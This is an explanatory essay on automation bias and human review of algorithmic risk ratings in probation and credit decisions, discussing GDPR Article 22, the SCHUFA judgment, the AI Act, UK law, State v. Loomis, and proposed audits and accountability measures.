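Imagine a service whose tool rates people "high" or "standard" risk. An officer must confirm or change each rating, and anyone whose final rating is "high" must wear a tag and stay at home at night. The officer spends two minutes on each of 100 people and confirms 97 of the ratings.

At 250 words a minute, she could read about 500 words of each person's file in two minutes. A 50-page file of 20,000 words would take her 80 minutes. If she has never met these people, she can't have considered their files properly. But if she has supervised them for a year, two minutes might be enough to confirm what she already thought.

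A high agreement rate doesn't prove deference, as the override figures from other agencies showed. It also matters which ratings she changed. Suppose the tool rated 20 of the 100 people "high". Her agreement rate is 97% whichever three ratings she changed. If all three were among those 20, she spared three people a tag. If all three were among the other 80, she tagged three people in addition to the 20.

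### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An agency might try to avoid this rule by having an employee click "confirm".

The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a ruling by the EU's highest court (the CJEU) better known as the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender refused a woman credit after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked SCHUFA what information it held about her. It gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that the lenders made the actual decisions.

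The CJEU ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The CJEU also worried about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

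Such a decision is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it and protects the person's rights. The protections must include the person's right to have a human intervene, to give their side and to challenge the decision.

*Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), an article published by the French data protection authority, says the court found that bank employees' involvement was not meaningful because they always followed the score. This overstates the judgment, which was based on how much the score determined the outcome. The court never examined what the employees did.

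On that test, the officer looks worst if she tagged all 20 people the tool rated "high". The service might reply that colleagues who had not seen the ratings would have tagged 18 of the 20, so the files explain most of her decisions. The CJEU did not have to decide what such evidence would prove.

The SCHUFA judgment also concerned credit. A separate EU directive applies when police and probation services handle data to prevent crime or carry out sentences. It contains a similar ban on solely automated decisions, but the judgment doesn't settle how strictly courts should read that ban.

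Article 22 may change. The European Commission proposed amending it, which the campaign network EDRi, in *The Digital Omnibus*, saw as weakening a key safeguard, but an early draft by the member states dropped the amendment. In October 2026, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* announced the member states' agreed position on the wider GDPR reform. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that they still had to negotiate with the European Parliament.

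### The AI Act and automation bias

The EU's AI Act regulates the tool itself, alongside Article 22, which covers the decision. Article 14 of the Act requires developers of high-risk systems (whom it calls "providers") to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The Act generally classes tools that assess the risk of reoffending as high-risk, but a simple points table may not count as AI under the Act.

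Article 14 also requires that the person be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the system, and calls this tendency automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that this is the only psychological bias the Act mentions. As far as they know, no earlier EU law explicitly mentioned any cognitive bias.

They argue that the Act puts this duty on the wrong party, or on only one of the parties that should have it. The provider has to make awareness possible, but the bias arises in the agency that uses the tool. In our example, the provider could put a warning on the screen while the service gives the officer two minutes per person. The Act does, however, require agencies to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills.

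Enforcement would also be difficult. To prove that automation bias affected the officer, a regulator would have to know what she would have decided without it. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards under the Act refer to current research on how people use AI, and that both providers and agencies be accountable for following those standards.

Article 14 did not yet apply in December 2026. The European Union had postponed it from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for reoffending tools and other systems that count as high-risk because of their use. For systems already in use by then, the rules apply only after a significant change of design, although public authorities must bring even unchanged systems into line by 2 August 2030. Agencies already have to support their staff's understanding of AI, but the amended Act doesn't require them to guarantee any particular level of understanding.

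### Meaningful human involvement in Britain

Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The idea is that a human must really consider the decision and be able to change it. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which includes using personal data to predict how someone will behave. Ministers can make more detailed rules. Parallel provisions cover law enforcement, including probation.

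The Act allows solely automated decisions more widely than the law it replaced, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. But the agency must generally tell the person about the decision, let them respond to and contest it, and have a human intervene if they ask.

This could give an agency a reason to exaggerate what its staff do. The service owes the tagged man these particular safeguards unless the officer's two minutes count as meaningful. An officer who passes the legal test but adds nothing could therefore leave him with fewer rights under the Act than if the service had openly automated the decision.

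Older rules of British administrative law would still apply. When Parliament gives an official discretion, she has to exercise it herself. She can't "fetter" it by blindly following a policy, or delegate it to an outsider without permission. Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024), in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, argue that uncritical reliance on a tool probably breaks these rules. An official may be fettering her discretion if she always follows her department's own algorithm, or delegating it if she always follows a company's software. They expect more litigation over public-sector algorithms, but found that automation bias had not been a major concern of procedural fairness law in any of the six other countries they examined.

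A court applying these rules would ask whether the officer was willing to make exceptions. Her three changes are slight evidence that she was, but an instruction from her manager to confirm all "high" ratings would count heavily against the service.

### The *Loomis* ruling

The best-known American case is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two charges after police linked him to a drive-by shooting. The judge referred to his high COMPAS scores at sentencing and gave him six years in prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't check the scores' accuracy because the developer kept the weights secret, and that scores based on groups denied him an individual sentence.

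The court upheld the sentence. Loomis could check the answers and public records that went into the scores, even though he could not check the calculation. But the court restricted how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use a score to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether he can be supervised safely in the community. Judges must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Reports that contain the scores must also carry warnings, for example that the scores rest on group data and that some studies have raised concerns about racial disparities.

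A judge can meet the requirement for independent factors too easily. Suppose she cites a man's previous convictions alongside his score. The convictions are a legitimate reason for a sentence, but they also raised the score, so they are not independent evidence of risk. She may also have looked for supporting factors only after seeing the score. In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to also address the tool's relevance, strengths and weaknesses on the record.

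The warnings might help. Zerilli and colleagues mention emerging evidence from simulated trials that telling judges about risk tools' relatively low accuracy may reduce automation bias. But a standard warning is the same in every report, so a judge can't use it to work out which scores to doubt.

### Applying the tests

In 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a non-binding recommendation on AI in prisons and probation. It calls on services to use AI only where necessary and proportionate, to be able to explain its use, and to give people a human review of decisions that affect them. It also calls for AI to support, not replace, the relationship between staff and the people they supervise.

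The table applies all five sets of rules to the officer, some of them only by analogy.

| Rule | Question about the officer's 100 decisions | Evidence of real consideration |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Did the tool's rating largely determine who got a tag? | Conclusions she recorded before seeing the ratings, and what happened to the people rated "high" |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Could she understand the tool, notice her own overreliance and override it? | Relevant training, enough time, and wrong ratings that she caught |
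| UK Act of 2025 | Did she contribute to the decision, or did profiling produce it? | Power to change a rating, and facts from the file that she weighed |
| *Loomis* | Do other factors independently support each tag? | Reasons that go beyond facts the rating already counts |
| Council of Europe | Was each tag necessary, and can the person get a human review? | Notes of a conversation with him, and a reviewer who can remove the tag |

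None of these rules sets a minimum time or a maximum agreement rate. If a log records two minutes per person, a court should be suspicious, but the service could still answer that suspicion by showing what the officer knew beforehand.

### Can people do what the law expects?

Ben Green, who ran the bail and loan experiments with Yiling Chen, thinks laws like these rest on a mistake. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that people generally can't correct the tools' mistakes as the policies require. He also argued that the promise of human correction makes flawed tools look acceptable. When critics complain that a tool is inaccurate, the agency can answer that a human makes the final decision. If that decision is bad, the agency can blame the human and keep the tool.

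To correct a tool, the human decider has to know when it is likely to be wrong and when their own judgement is likely to be better. Barot notes that participants in Green and Chen's 2019 experiment could not evaluate either the algorithm's performance or their own. She also describes a study by Jacobs and colleagues in which clinicians chose treatments for fictitious patients. The clinicians did about equally well with and without a system's recommendations, and worse than the system alone in both cases. Clinicians who saw a wrong recommendation did worse than those who had not seen it.

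Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, explain why it is difficult to recognise when an AI system has failed. Anyone can see that a shovel is broken. An MRI scanner is more complicated, but radiologists learn to recognise its common failures, such as a blurred image when a patient doesn't hold his breath. AI systems rarely give such signals, so the user has to rely on a general claim about the system's reliability, which doesn't help her identify the cases where it is wrong.

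The child protection workers in Allegheny County were less likely to follow mistaken scores, so Green's first objection is too strong if it means that people can never correct a tool. But the Dutch probation staff had little chance of noticing their tool's errors. Whether a person can oversee a tool therefore depends on the tool and the job, and a law that assumes they can will often be wrong.

Green's proposal would require agencies to test that assumption. They would have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that people can oversee it in the proposed way. The public could then review the plan and reject it before the agency adopted it.

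### Who answers for the decision?

All these rules leave a human formally responsible, which can make that person more careful or more defensive. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers. Many didn't consider risk tools such as COMPAS particularly reliable, but preferred to use them because this reduced the personal and professional risks of their decisions. The researchers attribute this to institutional pressure.

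Blaming officers for outcomes makes the pressure worse. If an officer leaves 100 men untagged and each has a 10% risk, about ten will offend even if every estimate is right. People investigating one of those ten cases see only a bad result. It would be fairer to ask what the officer knew, what she checked and whether her reasons were good at the time.

An experiment by Skitka and colleagues, which Jovchevski and colleagues describe, suggests that the effect of accountability depends on what people have to answer for. Participants made fewer errors of both commission and omission when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance, but not when they had to answer only for a different part of the job, keeping a target centred on the screen. A service that judges its officers by how fast they clear their lists should likewise expect no reduction in these errors.

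Jovchevski and colleagues consider it negligent to ignore contrary evidence that a competent person could reasonably have found, unless an unreasonable workload made checking impractical. If the service allowed only two minutes per person, its managers, rather than the officer, should answer for the decisions that nobody had time to consider.

### Checks by the institution

An agency can also audit its decisions, so that it doesn't rely on one officer's vigilance to catch errors. Supervisors often review only overrides, because those need approval. In our example, they would review three decisions and ignore the other 97, where most of the uncorrected errors are likely to be. A better audit would draw a random sample from both groups and give the files to reviewers who had not seen the ratings.

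The agency could also plant errors. Airport security systems sometimes insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to see whether staff notice them. A probation service could give officers closed cases with deliberately wrong ratings, so that no mistake would affect a real person. If an officer confirmed all ten wrong ratings she received, she probably catches fewer than 26% of such errors, because someone who caught 26% would miss all ten only about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰). The test works only if the planted errors resemble real ones. An officer might notice a rating of "high" for a man with no record but miss an error in the weights.

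A third check is to record reasons for every decision. Jovchevski and colleagues point out that when staff must justify only their departures from a tool, disagreeing becomes more work than agreeing. Suppose an override takes 20 minutes of writing and an agreement takes none. An officer who thinks 15 of the 100 ratings are wrong has to spend five extra hours writing to override them. If every decision needs five minutes of writing, she spends more than eight hours on the whole list, but she no longer saves time by agreeing.

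When staff give reasons for agreeing with the tool, the tagged man also has something to contest. If they tell him "You were convicted of assault in March and have missed three appointments since" rather than "I agree with the tool", he can point out the clerk's mistake. Staff may resort to stock phrases, and a language model can now write plausible reasons in seconds, so auditors would have to compare a sample of the reasons with the files.

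These checks answer part of Green's criticism because they measure whether human oversight works. An agency could still use them as another excuse to keep a poor tool. That risk depends on whether someone has the power to withdraw the tool when officers miss the planted errors or the audit goes badly.

### Deferring to a tool that is right

Suppose the checks go well and the tool proves more accurate than the officers. An officer might then decide simply to follow it.

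Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational, particularly when a system reliably does much better than people at something they can't verify. They object when someone follows a system's output despite having seen evidence against it. They argue that a person who makes a high-stakes decision has a duty to justify it with reasons that apply to the particular case. Saying that the tool is usually right gives a reason to trust it, but not a reason specific to the person the decision affects.

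Their examples of this bias involve wrong advice, but the argument seems to apply to right advice as well. The officer might know that a man has moved in with his sister and believe this makes a tag unnecessary, but tag him anyway because the tool is usually right. Even if the rating was accurate and his sister's support made little difference, the officer couldn't have told him why. She had never worked that out, so he would have got the right result without anyone properly considering his case.

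Jovchevski and colleagues also argue that such deference can undermine the officer's own autonomy, because she acts against her judgement. They admit that following the tool may be consistent with everything she believes if she has good grounds for thinking it is more reliable than she is. In that case, the problem arises only if she keeps trusting the tool after it has repeatedly proved wrong.

The opposing view is that refusing to follow a more accurate tool also wrongs people. Zerilli and colleagues say that when a system performs substantially better than humans, an organisation should effectively bar them from interfering with its outputs. Their argument is about performance, but it can also be made in terms of rights. Suppose that among 1,000 people, officers needlessly tag 120 and the tool would needlessly tag only 80, with no difference in crime. Forty more people then have to stay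 at home every night because the service prefers human judgement, and an officer's careful thought about their cases does little to make up for that.

Much of this conflict disappears if the officer relies on a good tool only for the probability estimate, as a doctor relies on a laboratory's blood test without repeating the chemistry. The tool's record of accuracy is a good reason to believe the estimate, but it doesn't show that the assault conviction belongs to this man or that a 30% risk justifies keeping him at home, so the officer has to make those judgements herself and answer for them.

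Accuracy and the right to be heard still conflict when the decider knows something the tool doesn't but tends to misjudge how much it matters, as most of the bail judges who overruled an algorithm apparently did. Suppose officers override the tool in 30 of 1,000 cases, and are right in 12 and wrong in 18. Banning overrides would reduce errors by six, but officers could no longer act on what the 12 people had told them, however good those people's reasons were. A legislature might reasonably accept six extra errors so that everyone gets a hearing that can change the result, but the 18 people the officers misjudged would have grounds to object.
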